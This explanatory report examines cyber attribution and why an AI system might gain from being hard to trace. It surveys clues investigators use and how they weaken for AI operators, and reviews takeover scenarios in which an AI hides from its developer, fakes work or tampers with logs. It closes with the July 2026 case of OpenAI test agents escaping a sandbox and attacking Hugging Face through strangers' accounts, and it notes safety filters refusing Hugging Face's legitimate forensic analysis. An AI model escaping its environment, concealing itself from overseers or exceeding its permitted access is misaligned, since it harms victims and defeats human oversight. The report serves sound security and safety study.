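# Anonymity and the difficulty of attribution as advantages for AI systems acting through computer networks

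## What attribution is and why an AI system would gain from avoiding it

In computer security, attribution means finding out who or what is responsible for a cyberattack. It follows an intrusion, in which somebody gets into a computer or network without permission and reads, copies, changes or destroys data, or uses the machine to reach another. Police forces, intelligence agencies and security companies do attribution. Without it, a government doesn't know whom to arrest, sanction or retaliate against. AI systems now carry out intrusions too, and some writers on AI risk expect a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, to benefit from being hard to trace.

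### Why an attack does not show its author

The victim of an intrusion sees only its effects. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) gives the example of an office worker, Bill, who finds that a spreadsheet of staff salaries has vanished from his computer. Network records show that the computer of his supervisor, Susan, deleted it the evening before, but Susan denies doing it. The records are correct, but they don't establish who was responsible. Susan may be lying or may have forgotten, somebody may have tricked her into deleting the file, or an intruder may have worked through her machine.

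Lin's longer example crosses more borders. Somebody takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas whose 84-year-old owner, Karen, knows nothing about it. George, at a keyboard in Greece, has broken into Karen's computer and is using it as a stepping stone. He is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group. Two weeks earlier, the head of that group had dinner with a friend in the FSB, Russia's security service. The friend mentioned having problems with something at a facility in San Francisco, but they did not talk about hacking.

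Investigators have to trace this chain backwards. The attacked computer holds the network address of Karen's machine, which leads them to the company that sells Karen internet access. With a subpoena they can ask which customer was using the address at the time, but the company may have deleted its logs, or may share one address among many customers. If the company identifies Karen, they can get a warrant to search Karen's computer, where they may find malicious software that regularly contacts an address in Greece. They then have to repeat the process under another country's law. The trail can stop at any link, and tools such as Tor, which encrypts traffic and passes it through relays around the world, make that more likely.

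### The levels at which "who did it" has an answer

Lin uses the story to distinguish three things an intrusion can be attributed to: a computer, an operator and a sponsor. The computer is Karen's, and behind it the one in Greece. The operator is the person or team that carries out the intrusion step by step, here George. The sponsor is the state or organization, if there is one, on whose behalf the operator acts. Identifying the computer does not establish who used it, since a thief with George's password would leave the same traces, and identifying George does not establish whom he was working for. Naming the sponsor is also partly a political question, because a case exists for blaming Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and there is no agreed convention for choosing among them.

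An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps, adds further levels to attribution. Its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and runs its commands, usually sits on a machine that the customer controls. The model usually runs at a provider, a company that serves models to many customers and keeps records of their accounts. An investigator can therefore ask separately which model chose the steps, which account paid for it, and which developer trained it. Because unrelated customers use the same model at the same time, identifying the model narrows the search only a little.

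*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines "agent attribution" at the account level as working out, from an observed interaction with an agent, who is responsible for having deployed it. The paper says agents "are not inherently more anonymous than humans", because they use the same networks and accounts and leave much the same data behind. Attribution is difficult because the evidence is split between the victim and the provider. The victim can see the harmful actions and the network traffic, but neither identifies the provider or the account. The provider has the model's inputs and outputs, filed by account and time, but cannot see what the agent did to others.

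For attacks by states, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a scheme with three findings: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. It writes the whole attribution as a triple,

A_total = (A_tech, A_op, A_cmd),

in which a finding in one place does not entail a finding in another. The technical finding, for instance, holds against a state when forensic evidence such as code, servers and timing establishes that a system under that state's effective control carried out the operation. The scheme is useful for seeing what is odd about an attack that nobody ordered. Its third place has no true entry, however good the investigation.

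Responsibility can be disputed even when all the facts are known. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at the request of someone other than the owner. What happened is clear, but the paper does not try to settle whether the blame belongs to the agent, to the framework developers who gave it unrestricted access to the machine, or to the provider whose training left it so easy to persuade.

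### Three cases

The number of these levels that have an answer depends on how the AI system came to attack someone. Three cases differ enough that this report treats them separately throughout.

In the first, a person directs the system. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage against roughly thirty targets, and a single person who used Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. A series of intrusions like these is an AI-run campaign if an AI system chooses and carries out most of the steps, whether or not a person ordered it.

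In the second case, a system running on its developer's own computers does something nobody intended, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. In the third case, the system runs on computers that no responsible party controls, because it has copied itself there or somebody has released it. Most takeover scenarios reach this third situation.

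| Level | A person directs the system | Under the developer's roof, unintended | On computers no responsible party controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Rented or hijacked machines | The developer's machines, then any the system has broken into | Rented or hijacked machines |
| Operator | The AI system, with the person who set its task | The AI system | The AI system |
| Sponsor | The person's employer, gang or government, if any | None | None |
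| Model | Usually one that a provider hosts | Possibly an unreleased one | A copy, possibly altered |
| Account | A customer's | The developer's own | None, unless the system also uses a hosted model |
| Developer | A company that did not order the attack | The company in whose care it happened | Whoever trained the model, now without control of it |

Real incidents will not always fit these cases. A company might set an agent to watch a competitor's prices, and the agent might flood the competitor's servers with requests. Investigators would have a customer account to look for, as with a criminal's agent, but no one would have ordered an attack. A system can also move from one case to another. Several of the arguments below depend on a system moving from its developer's machines to machines of its own.

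### The argument that hiding is an advantage

This idea predates AI hacking. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that an AI system with a final goal its makers would reject might conceal its plan until it is so strong that "the sponsor and everybody else will be unable to resist". (The sponsor here is the backer of the AI system, not of an attack.) Such a system would be hiding an intention, and may not have attacked anyone yet.

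Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how an AI system could pass its activity off as human. The essay assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities want to overthrow humanity, and asks how they could do it. In one version, people have been cautious and run only a few such systems. One system breaks into enough servers to make some copies of itself, recruits a few human allies, earns money and acquires more servers. It could do all this "in difficult-to-detect ways", and to an onlooker it might seem "like a set of humans renting a bunch of servers" for financial trading. Nobody has to appear in person to rent a server. If human allies hold the lease, the system's base is human property on paper, and the authorities would find it hard to notice and to act against.

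Sable, the fictional AI system in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. It chooses not to because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants", a line quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes similar caution over a much longer period, arguing that a digital system could favor "a restrained, covert approach" because it does not age and can put off its reward.

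Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. About 17,000 people were behind these accounts, with an average of nearly ninety agents each. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that identity, authorship and accountability become much harder to trace at such ratios. Their example belongs to the first case because there are people behind every agent, but they add that AI systems can increasingly function as actors themselves.

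These passages are about secrecy in general, which includes hiding an intrusion altogether as well as hiding who carried it out. Applied only to attribution, the argument is that an AI system could gain three things, each under a certain condition: more time, a response that hits somebody else, and freedom from the threat of punishment.

Jacob Steinhardt's *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023) imagines AI systems already in open conflict with people, and notes that with each day they survive "they have time to hack into more computers", which adds to their combined thinking power. Hiding would also give them this time before the conflict begins. The time consists of dwell time, which runs from an intruder's entry to its discovery, and attribution lag, which runs from discovery to the identification of whoever was responsible. Difficult attribution lengthens only the lag, and that helps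 the intruder only if defenders must identify it before they can respond. If the victim can fix the vulnerability and remove an unidentified intruder, the longer lag helps little.

Exercises at RAND, a US research organization, give some support to the idea that blaming the wrong attacker would misdirect a government's response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports four sessions in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for moves to forestall China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.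 If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They judged these options mutually exclusive, so a government that settled on the wrong culprit would undermine the right response as well as delay it.

A few dozen people in two-hour role-plays are thin evidence of what a government would do, but the choice they faced has the same structure whoever makes it. An AI system gains from misattribution only if the evidence also fits another suspect and the victim acts on the mistake before discovering it. In some published scenarios, an AI system deliberately sets two states against each other. The RAND players also looked for steps that would be right whoever was guilty, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. An AI system gains less from a false trail as more of the response consists of such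 steps.

The remaining gain is that an AI system that avoids attribution is harder to deter. Deterrence means keeping somebody from doing something by making them expect to suffer for it. It requires a party able to punish, a way to find out whom to punish, and a target that knows of the threat and cares about it. Lin argues that if nobody can tell who is responsible for an attack, nobody can punish them, and the next attack becomes difficult to deter. Even a risk of exposure gives an attacker a reason to hold back, and Lin bases the possibility of deterrence in cyberspace on that risk. A Stimson Center report on cyber deterrence (2025) adds that companies can help to identify attackers but only governments can impose legal and economic sanctions, and that a lack of political resolve is a bigger obstacle than technology.

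An AI system might escape deterrence even after everyone knows what it did. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that nobody may be legally responsible for a crime committed by an AI system, because the system is not a legal person and neither its developer nor the user who prompted it could predict what it would do. Sanctions may also fail to change an agent's behavior. In a simulated society of AI agents studied in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. Among all the sanctioned agents, the median time to the next crime was one hour of game time. However, Anchor's instructions were to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. The paper suggests that deterrence may depend on the goals an agent is given.

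Immunity therefore requires that no person or company can be held responsible for the system, and that the system itself does not change course when it expects a loss. The second condition is hard to reconcile with the stories above. Bostrom's AI system and Sable both hide because they expect people to stop them otherwise, so the prospect of a loss already affects what they do.

### Hiding from the developer

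A human hacker has to worry about the victim and the police. An AI system running on its developer's or provider's machines faces a more immediate risk, because the company that runs it can switch it off, while the victim can only expel it from one network. Chocron and colleagues list what a provider can do once it has found the right session: warn the account holder, restrict the agent, or suspend or terminate it. A developer can also retrain the model and so remove the goal the system was protecting. Either company can stop a run on suspicion alone, without first proving anything to a court or another government.

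The takeover arguments reflect this. Bostrom names the sponsor before "everybody else". Karnofsky imagines AI systems that find and exploit security holes in the servers of the company running them to keep up a "fakery", in which they seem to work hard on the company's business while using its server farm as their headquarters. Sable holds back on the Riemann hypothesis during a run by its developer, the fictional company Galvanic. Copies of Sable later break into Galvanic to replace the smaller model it is preparing with one that Sable designed.

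Hiding from a developer takes different skills from hiding from a victim. Stepping stones like Karen's computer don't help against a developer that can log everything the model reads and writes. The system would have to make those logs look like ordinary work, tamper with them, or do its important thinking in a form the developer cannot read. Once the system runs on machines it controls, the developer can no longer log its activity or shut it down. The system then has to hide from the owners of those machines and from anyone who might lead investigators to the machines.

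## The clues investigators use, and which of them remain without a human operator

Most investigations begin with a small technical oddity. A program on an office computer matches a known piece of malware, or a machine keeps contacting an address that nobody in the company recognizes. Security staff call these traces indicators of compromise, and Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe three kinds. An atomic indicator is a single item, such as an internet address or a domain name. A computed indicator is typically a hash, a short value calculated from a file, which scanners use to recognize identical files on other computers. A behavioral indicator combines several actions, such as a run of similar emails to junior employees followed by remote logins from their machines. Such a combination sometimes fits one known group.

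### From the first alert to a judgment

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers. On the tactical layer, forensic specialists establish how the intruder got in, what code ran and which machines it reached. On the operational layer, analysts combine those findings with non-technical information, such as the politics of the region, and form competing hypotheses about the operation and the kind of attacker able to run it. On the strategic layer, senior analysts and officials ask who was responsible and why, and look for weak points in the hypotheses. The order can vary. An intelligence agency may hear of an operation before any alarm goes off, and specialists often return to the logs when analysts form a new hypothesis. Certainty tends to fall from the tactical layer to the strategic one, because logs can show how an intruder got in but seldom reveal the motive.

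The damage largely determines how much time and money anyone spends on finding the attacker, and a company that sees no harm may just improve its defenses. An AI system that broke in only to use some computing power could escape attribution simply because no one investigated.

Timo Steffens's *Attribution of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2020) describes how analysts work. An advanced persistent threat is a hacking group, often working for a state, that attacks many victims over a long period. Steffens, who started in this field at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, explained his four phases of attribution in an interview with O'Donnell-Welch: collect, cluster, charge and communicate. Analysts gather data, group similar attacks together, try to identify the country, organization or people responsible, and decide what to publish. He considers clustering the hardest phase. Security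 companies usually agree on a hacking group's country of origin but argue about which servers and malware belong to it.

Once analysts have used clustering to match an attack to a known group, they can also adopt earlier findings about that group and skip most of the remaining work. This only helps if the operator has a history, and a new AI system has none. Analysts must then either start from nothing or risk matching the system to a human group it resembles.

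Investigators use these clues to reach an estimate. Rid and Buchanan recommend the vocabulary of intelligence analysis, in which words such as "likely" or "almost certainly" stand for rough probabilities. Intelligence agencies often add a confidence level (low, moderate or high), which rates the sources and reasoning behind the estimate. An agency can therefore call a suspect likely and still have low confidence in that judgment. Governments don't all use the same scale. SWP's *Attribution* (2021), a German foreign policy institute's study of European Union cyber sanctions, called for a common probability scale among the member states. Steffens told The Record, in *Cyber Attribution Is More Art Than Science*, that the industry is now good at naming countries, but that naming an organization or a person remains very difficult.

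A clue changes an estimate only if it is likelier under one explanation than under another. In the notation of probability, it multiplies the odds between suspects A and B by

P(clue | A) / P(clue | B).

Nobody has reliable figures to put into this ratio, and Rid and Buchanan distrust attempts to calculate attribution. But the ratio helps explain why clues can be weaker when the operator is an AI system. Activity during Moscow office hours is evidence for a Russian team because a Brazilian team would rarely work those hours. If an AI system could be active during those hours for any sponsor, or for none, the ratio is close to one and the clue provides almost no evidence.

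### What each clue is worth

| Clue | What it shows about a human group | How reliable it has been | When the operator is an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and domains | Links between operations, sometimes a customer or a location | Good for links, poor for names | Persists |
| Payments | Who rented the servers or received the money | Good if the account is genuine | Persists, but may end at somebody else's account |
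| Reused code | Common authors or suppliers | High for rare code, low for public tools | Weakens, and may lead to the builder |
| Tradecraft | A team's habits and training | Fair, and falling as groups share methods | Misleads easily |
| Working hours | Time zone, holidays and office routine | Fair over many timestamps | Disappears, or shows the hours of the person in charge |
| Language | Where the authors may come from | Low by itself | Misleads |
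| Choice of targets | What the sponsor wants | Good for narrowing the field, weak as proof | Persists, but the motive may be unfamiliar |
| Intercepted communications | Orders and discussions | High, but few states can collect them | Disappears if nobody gave orders, though machine traffic remains |
| Human sources | Membership and sponsorship | High when available | Disappears, except among people who built or help the system |
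| Mistakes | Names, addresses and past identities | Often the best evidence there is | Persists, but exposes no private life |

Attackers, whether human teams or AI systems, need machines to send commands and receive stolen data. They hijack, rent or own these machines. Setting up new servers takes money and effort, so groups often reuse them across operations, which lets investigators link those operations. Finding out who the attackers are is harder. Steffens told The Record that domain registration data is always fake, but the company hosting a rented server may have logs and customer details.

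Somebody also has to pay for a rented server. The payment may lead investigators to a card, a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet, although thieves pay with other people's cards. An AI system could control a wallet by itself, but it cannot open a bank account in its own name, so any account it pays from belongs to a helper or to a victim of theft. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies rent the servers, and investigators who traced the payments would find them.

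Reused code has provided some of the firmest links. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, shared key modules with a spying program called Duqu. Few people had access to those modules, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both programs. Code that anyone can download is a much weaker clue, and many groups now rely on free security-testing tools. AI makes matching harder still. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's threat analysts, who have identified at least five malware families that use language models to write or disguise code during an attack. If a model writes a new program for each victim, investigators may find no shared modules.

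The difficulty of an attack can also reduce the number of suspects. Stuxnet's developers used four or five previously unknown vulnerabilities, and they needed centrifuges of the Iranian type to test the program on. Rid and Buchanan conclude that few governments, and probably nobody else, could have done it. An AI system that finds vulnerabilities by itself undermines the inference from skill, because a small gang, or no human at all, might be behind an attack that once required a state. The inference from equipment still holds, because a system able to write such a program would still need centrifuges to test it on.

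Tradecraft, the techniques and habits by which investigators recognize a hacking group, was becoming less useful as a clue before AI systems began hacking. Members change jobs and take their tools and ideas with them, and a group that attacked ten years ago probably has different people today. Steffens, speaking to The Record, compared such groups to painters' workshops. Art historians could attribute some paintings only after they realized that an assistant had painted the background.

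Balassone and colleagues had the model Claude Opus 4.6 play five known groups from Russia, China and North Korea in simulated networks. In the ten runs in which it took over the network, 55 to 80 percent of its techniques appeared in the public profile of the group it was playing. They argue that investigators could plausibly mistake it for the real groups. However, they took its instructions from the same catalog of profiles that they used for scoring, which is kept by the US research organization MITRE. The result therefore shows only that a model can follow a description of a group, and a system without such instructions might not resemble one. The model also tended toward the same methods in different roles, including one method that none of the profiles contained. Investigators might therefore be able to use its habits for fingerprinting, which means inferring from the traces which model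 or harness is at work. MITRE has also started to record AI-assisted attacks. Its catalog page *System Network Configuration Discovery* lists the breach of Mexican government bodies among older campaigns and malware.

Working hours are a more disputed clue. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers whose malware checked for instructions during office hours in Shanghai. The officers switched this off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Rid and Buchanan call such patterns easy to fake. Steffens told O'Donnell-Welch that they take more effort to fake than most clues, because an intruder cannot control every clock and log in the victim's network, and because the work is "a normal day job" for most professional hackers. The two views are partly about different evidence. Changing one timestamp inside a program is easy, but keeping foreign hours for months is unpleasant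 for people with families.

That second obstacle doesn't exist for a machine. If a person directs the AI system, the gaps in its activity may still match that person's daily schedule, because it has to wait for new tasks or approval. Without such a person, it may be active around the clock or follow a schedule that reflects only a setting in its harness.

Investigators also look to language for hints of origin. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, suspected that Spanish speakers had written the spying program Careto. Its developers had used computers with Spanish settings, and the code contained slang that a foreigner would be unlikely to know. Attackers can plant such words, but they often do it badly. Steffens told The Record about false clues full of grammatical errors and poor machine translation. Investigators can rely less on such mistakes to spot forgeries now that language models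 write many languages fluently. An AI system can also mislead investigators without forging anything, because the language of its notes and code comments may come from its instructions or training and need not match the nationality of whoever is responsible.

Investigators can infer a motive from the choice of targets. Theft of card numbers suggests criminals, while theft of political and military documents suggests an intelligence agency. Code used in the Ouroboros operation searched victims' files for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". When a person directs an AI system, the targets still reflect what that person wants. A system acting for itself might look for money, passwords and computing power, which ordinary criminals want too. If it has misunderstood a task, its targets may make no sense to anyone who hasn't seen the task.

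Investigators may then blame a familiar enemy. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who discover that local Shia activists attacked the state oil company and then assume, without sufficient evidence, that Iran ordered it. A victim could similarly blame a sponsor for an attack that an AI system carried out on its own.

Some of the best evidence comes from outside the attacked network. In the Moonlight Maze case, which came to light in 1998, spies had taken data from the US Defense Department, NASA, universities and other bodies. The FBI was initially overwhelmed. When the Defense Department joined the investigation in early 1999, its analysts added intercepted communications and human sources to the computer evidence. They also searched old aerial images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. With this added evidence, investigators could attribute the intrusions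 to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources available to an investigation its "aperture", and think only states have a wide enough range for the most sophisticated cases.

Access to many kinds of intelligence sources helps less when nobody ordered the attack. Investigators then have no telephone call about it to intercept and no disgruntled colleague to recruit. Failing to find such calls or informants does little to show that no human was involved, because a careful sponsor would also leave none to find. Agencies could still observe traffic between the machines involved and get information from people who helped the system, worked for its developer or noticed something strange on a server.

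Operators' mistakes supplied the most convincing published evidence in the cases that Rid and Buchanan examined. The founder of Silk Road, an illegal online drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier to ask for technical help, and a post under that name contained his real email address. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to turn on Tor before joining a chat that the FBI was watching. Both men were caught because these mistakes connected their online identities to their offline lives. An AI system also makes mistakes, but it has no offline life for them to reveal, so they are more likely to expose a server, an account or the task it was working on.

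### When the clues lead to the builder

Several of these clues concern how a tool was made rather than how it was used. Language settings and the time a program was compiled come from the computer on which it was written. Matching code shows that two programs have a common source, but their users may be different. The security company FireEye has described "digital quartermasters", suppliers that equip several hacking groups with the same software. Steffens likewise points out that a developer may give malware to one team and reuse part of it in the next job for another.

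When a human group carries out an intrusion, finding the person who built the tools often helps investigators even if someone else used them, because the builder and the operator usually share an employer, a contract or at least an acquaintance. With an AI system, the model's developer and the people who wrote the harness and the instructions may have no such connection, and investigators can find traces of their work in an intrusion that none of them wanted.

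Restraint can also mislead investigators. Richard Clarke, a former US security official, thought Stuxnet felt as if "a team of Washington lawyers" had governed its design, because it checked its target carefully before doing damage. Investigators read such caution as a sign of a state with legal oversight. But an AI model trained to avoid collateral damage might be just as careful with no lawyer or government involved.

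Evidence about who built an AI system is most useful while the system runs on its developer's own machines. Once it runs on computers that no responsible party controls, that evidence may still correctly identify the developer but be useless for locating the system.

### What an AI system cannot supply, and what it must leave

The Putter Panda investigation of 2014 shows how much attribution can depend on ordinary human life. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, started with an intruder who used the name "cpyy". Registration data connected the name to a man called Chen Ping. An online photo album had a folder labeled "office" with pictures of military hats and a building. Hartley used these details to locate the building in Shanghai, at the headquarters of the Chinese army's Unit 61486. Other security companies are more skeptical of research into individual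 identities, as Rid and Buchanan note, but they found Hartley's evidence convincing because it combined several sources.

An AI system acting alone could not have left that trail, because it has no salary, office, passport or holiday photographs. Investigators are usually trying to identify an organization, and they often reach it through one of its employees. Criminal cases also need a person because, as Steffens told The Record, prosecutors can indict only individuals.

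Running such a system leaves other traces. The model has to run on processors in a building that somebody owns and supplies with electricity. If it runs at a provider, it needs an account there, and the owners of rented or hijacked machines may notice the load or the bill. Commands have to reach the victim from some network address, and the results have to travel back, however many intermediate machines relay them.

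These traces identify only a computer or an account. That is seldom enough to stop an attack by a human group, because its members can rent another server the next day. It may be enough to stop an attack by an AI system acting alone, provided that investigators reach the machine running the model and no copies are running elsewhere.

### AI models as investigators

Rid and Buchanan argued in 2014 that no technical routine could fully automate attribution. Researchers have since tried parts of it with language models. Balassone and colleagues cite one of these studies, *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), for the finding that models give "inconsistent and overconfident" attributions. In that study, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to extract facts from 350 real threat reports, averaging about 3,000 words, and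 to supply facts about hacking groups from a name and a short description. These tasks are narrower than attribution because the models did not have to investigate an intrusion.

Without worked examples, the models extracted the right group from a report 87 to 89 percent of the time and gave the group's country correctly 70 to 78 percent of the time. Additional training on similar reports made the results worse. GPT-4o's score for group names, for example, fell from 87 to 68 percent. Mezzi and colleagues blame the length of real reports, which often mention other groups and earlier attacks.

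The evidence for inconsistency is weaker than the phrase suggests. Mezzi and colleagues repeated each request ten times with identical settings. The ranges for the average scores were at most 2 percentage points wide for extraction and 6 for facts about groups, although individual answers may have changed more. They tested confidence only on GPT-4o, by comparing the probability it assigned to its answers with how often they were right. The average gap was 16 percentage points for group names in reports and 19 for countries, and it rose to 38 for countries when the prompt included examples. Gaps that large make these probabilities a poor basis for a confidence level. But the measure counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, so it doesn't by itself show that the model was overconfident.

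*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) comes closer to attribution itself. Its agents extract the evidence, search a library of 2,199 threat reports, and propose a responsible group with a written justification. Rani and Shukla tested the system on 30 later reports, with web search turned off so that it could not look up the answers. With GPT-4o, it ranked the right group first in 63 percent of cases and the right country first in 87 percent. In one error it mistook the Russian group APT28 for APT29, which is also Russian, and in another it confused two North Korean groups. These results match Steffens's experience that countries are easier to identify than organizations.

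Thirty reports are a small sample, and the scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of three attempts. The answers treated as correct were the judgments of the companies that wrote the reports, so AURA's scores measure agreement with human analysts, who may have been wrong. More importantly for AI-run intrusions, Rani and Shukla define the answer as one of a set of known groups, so AURA could not give a correct answer if an unknown AI system were responsible.

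Other benchmarks focus on the tactical layer. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, lists CFA-Bench, a set of 20 forensic cases. GPT-4o again had the best reported success rate, at 23.5 percent. *DiagChain* (2026) tests whether agents can reconstruct the steps of an attack from clean, noisy or raw evidence. Its reference answers cite 1,533 items of evidence and omit another 11,300, some of which may also be relevant.

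A correct reconstruction is useful only to an official who can check it. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers and concluded that researchers have built security agents that can act, but not yet ones whose behavior others can audit. For example, GPT-4o rated AURA's justifications highly for fluency and coherence, but neither quality shows that the stated reasons were true or that they led to the answer.

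The AURA, CFA-Bench and Mezzi results come from 2024 models, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. But better models will not remove the shortage of evidence. Steffens told The Record that data is the main challenge in attribution. Police can seize a control server, and security companies receive reports from their products on customers' machines, but legal and contractual limits often prevent them from sharing what they have. An AI investigator working for either would have the same gaps in its evidence as the human analysts there.

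## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and how its source was found

In July 2026, Hugging Face had records of a break-in but did not know who was behind it. The intruders were OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment. OpenAI had records of the breakout but did not know that the models had gone on to attack Hugging Face. The companies combined their evidence on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended.

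### The route from OpenAI to Hugging Face

The models were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security vulnerabilities. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work in order to measure the most they could do. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to agents running an internal research model that it never meant to release. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, without its usual safeguards. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) puts Sol's share at roughly 5 percent in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations that OpenAI had allowed to study the agents' behavior.

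The test environment had no direct internet connection. Agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and they reached an outside website shortly after midnight UTC on July 8. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test. From July 9 they operated from an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They also kept files and credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) in a stranger's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11.

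The launchpad and the storage account belonged to people who had nothing to do with the attack, so they looked to Hugging Face much as Karen's computer did to the investigators in Lin's story. OpenAI describes the agents' detours as ways around its network restrictions, so hiding the source was probably a side effect.

### What Hugging Face found out by itself

Hugging Face detected the intruder through software that uses language models to sort security alerts, but the exact time of detection is uncertain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates it to "earlier this week". The last action in the company's reconstruction of the attack is from 14:14 UTC on July 13, so the dwell time was at most about 58 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Hugging Face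 ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would mean it knew by July 11.

While fighting the intruder, Hugging Face recovered some of the logs that the agents had left on the launchpad. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze when it published its disclosure, and it released a full technical timeline on July 27. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's summary, which counts about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters. Some of these actions took place elsewhere. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put 4,914 actions, more than a quarter of the total, on July 9 and 10, before the agents got into Hugging Face.

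Hugging Face correctly concluded from this material that an AI system had run the entire intrusion. One sign was that the actions came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run code. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* lists other signs the response team noticed, including thousands of lines of incoherent text in the logs and pointless commands straight after very skillful ones. Hugging Face also thought the harness came from security research, which was close to the truth.

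Hugging Face could not tell which model the agents were using. In its disclosure, it considered a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Either would have suggested that someone had obtained a model and directed it at Hugging Face. The company did not raise the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own models while testing them.

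To analyze the attack, Hugging Face first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish them from an attacker's requests for help. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. With GLM-5.2, the team deciphered most of the material that the agents had encrypted and did in hours what it said would usually take days.

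The refusals were a serious problem for the response team, but they probably did not delay the identification of the source. With better analysis of the logs, Hugging Face could have learned in more detail what the agents did, but not what was happening inside OpenAI's test environment.

### Suspects between July 16 and July 21

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it published its disclosure. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites a person familiar with the investigation who said Hugging Face had called the FBI. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation. Neither Hugging Face's account nor OpenAI's describes law enforcement as helping to find the source.

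The public still had no clear suspect on July 20, when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company had not attributed the attack or identified the type of model used. The article mentioned state hackers and cybercriminals only as groups that were starting to build AI tools of this kind.

After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most advanced models, "given the sophistication of the agent". Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes the post. Investigators likewise inferred what kind of attacker was behind Stuxnet from the skill it required, and here the inference pointed to the right kind of organization. But Delangue described the suspicion only after OpenAI had come forward, and the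 July 16 disclosure does not mention it. Several companies would also have fitted the description.

Schneier later asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis", he wrote. He was making a point about how people would have reacted, and offered no evidence that anyone had suspected China.

### What OpenAI already knew

OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehave in similar ways for weeks. Around May 26 an internal team observed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw agents using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

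Late on July 4, the package server failed under the agents' heavy use. The next day, responders found an unauthorized user on the server and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online on July 6. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight.

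On June 27, the responders knew which agents were responsible but let them continue. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew of harm to an outsider, and the company says its incident response leaders did not realize how significant the agents' communication was. It concedes that some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

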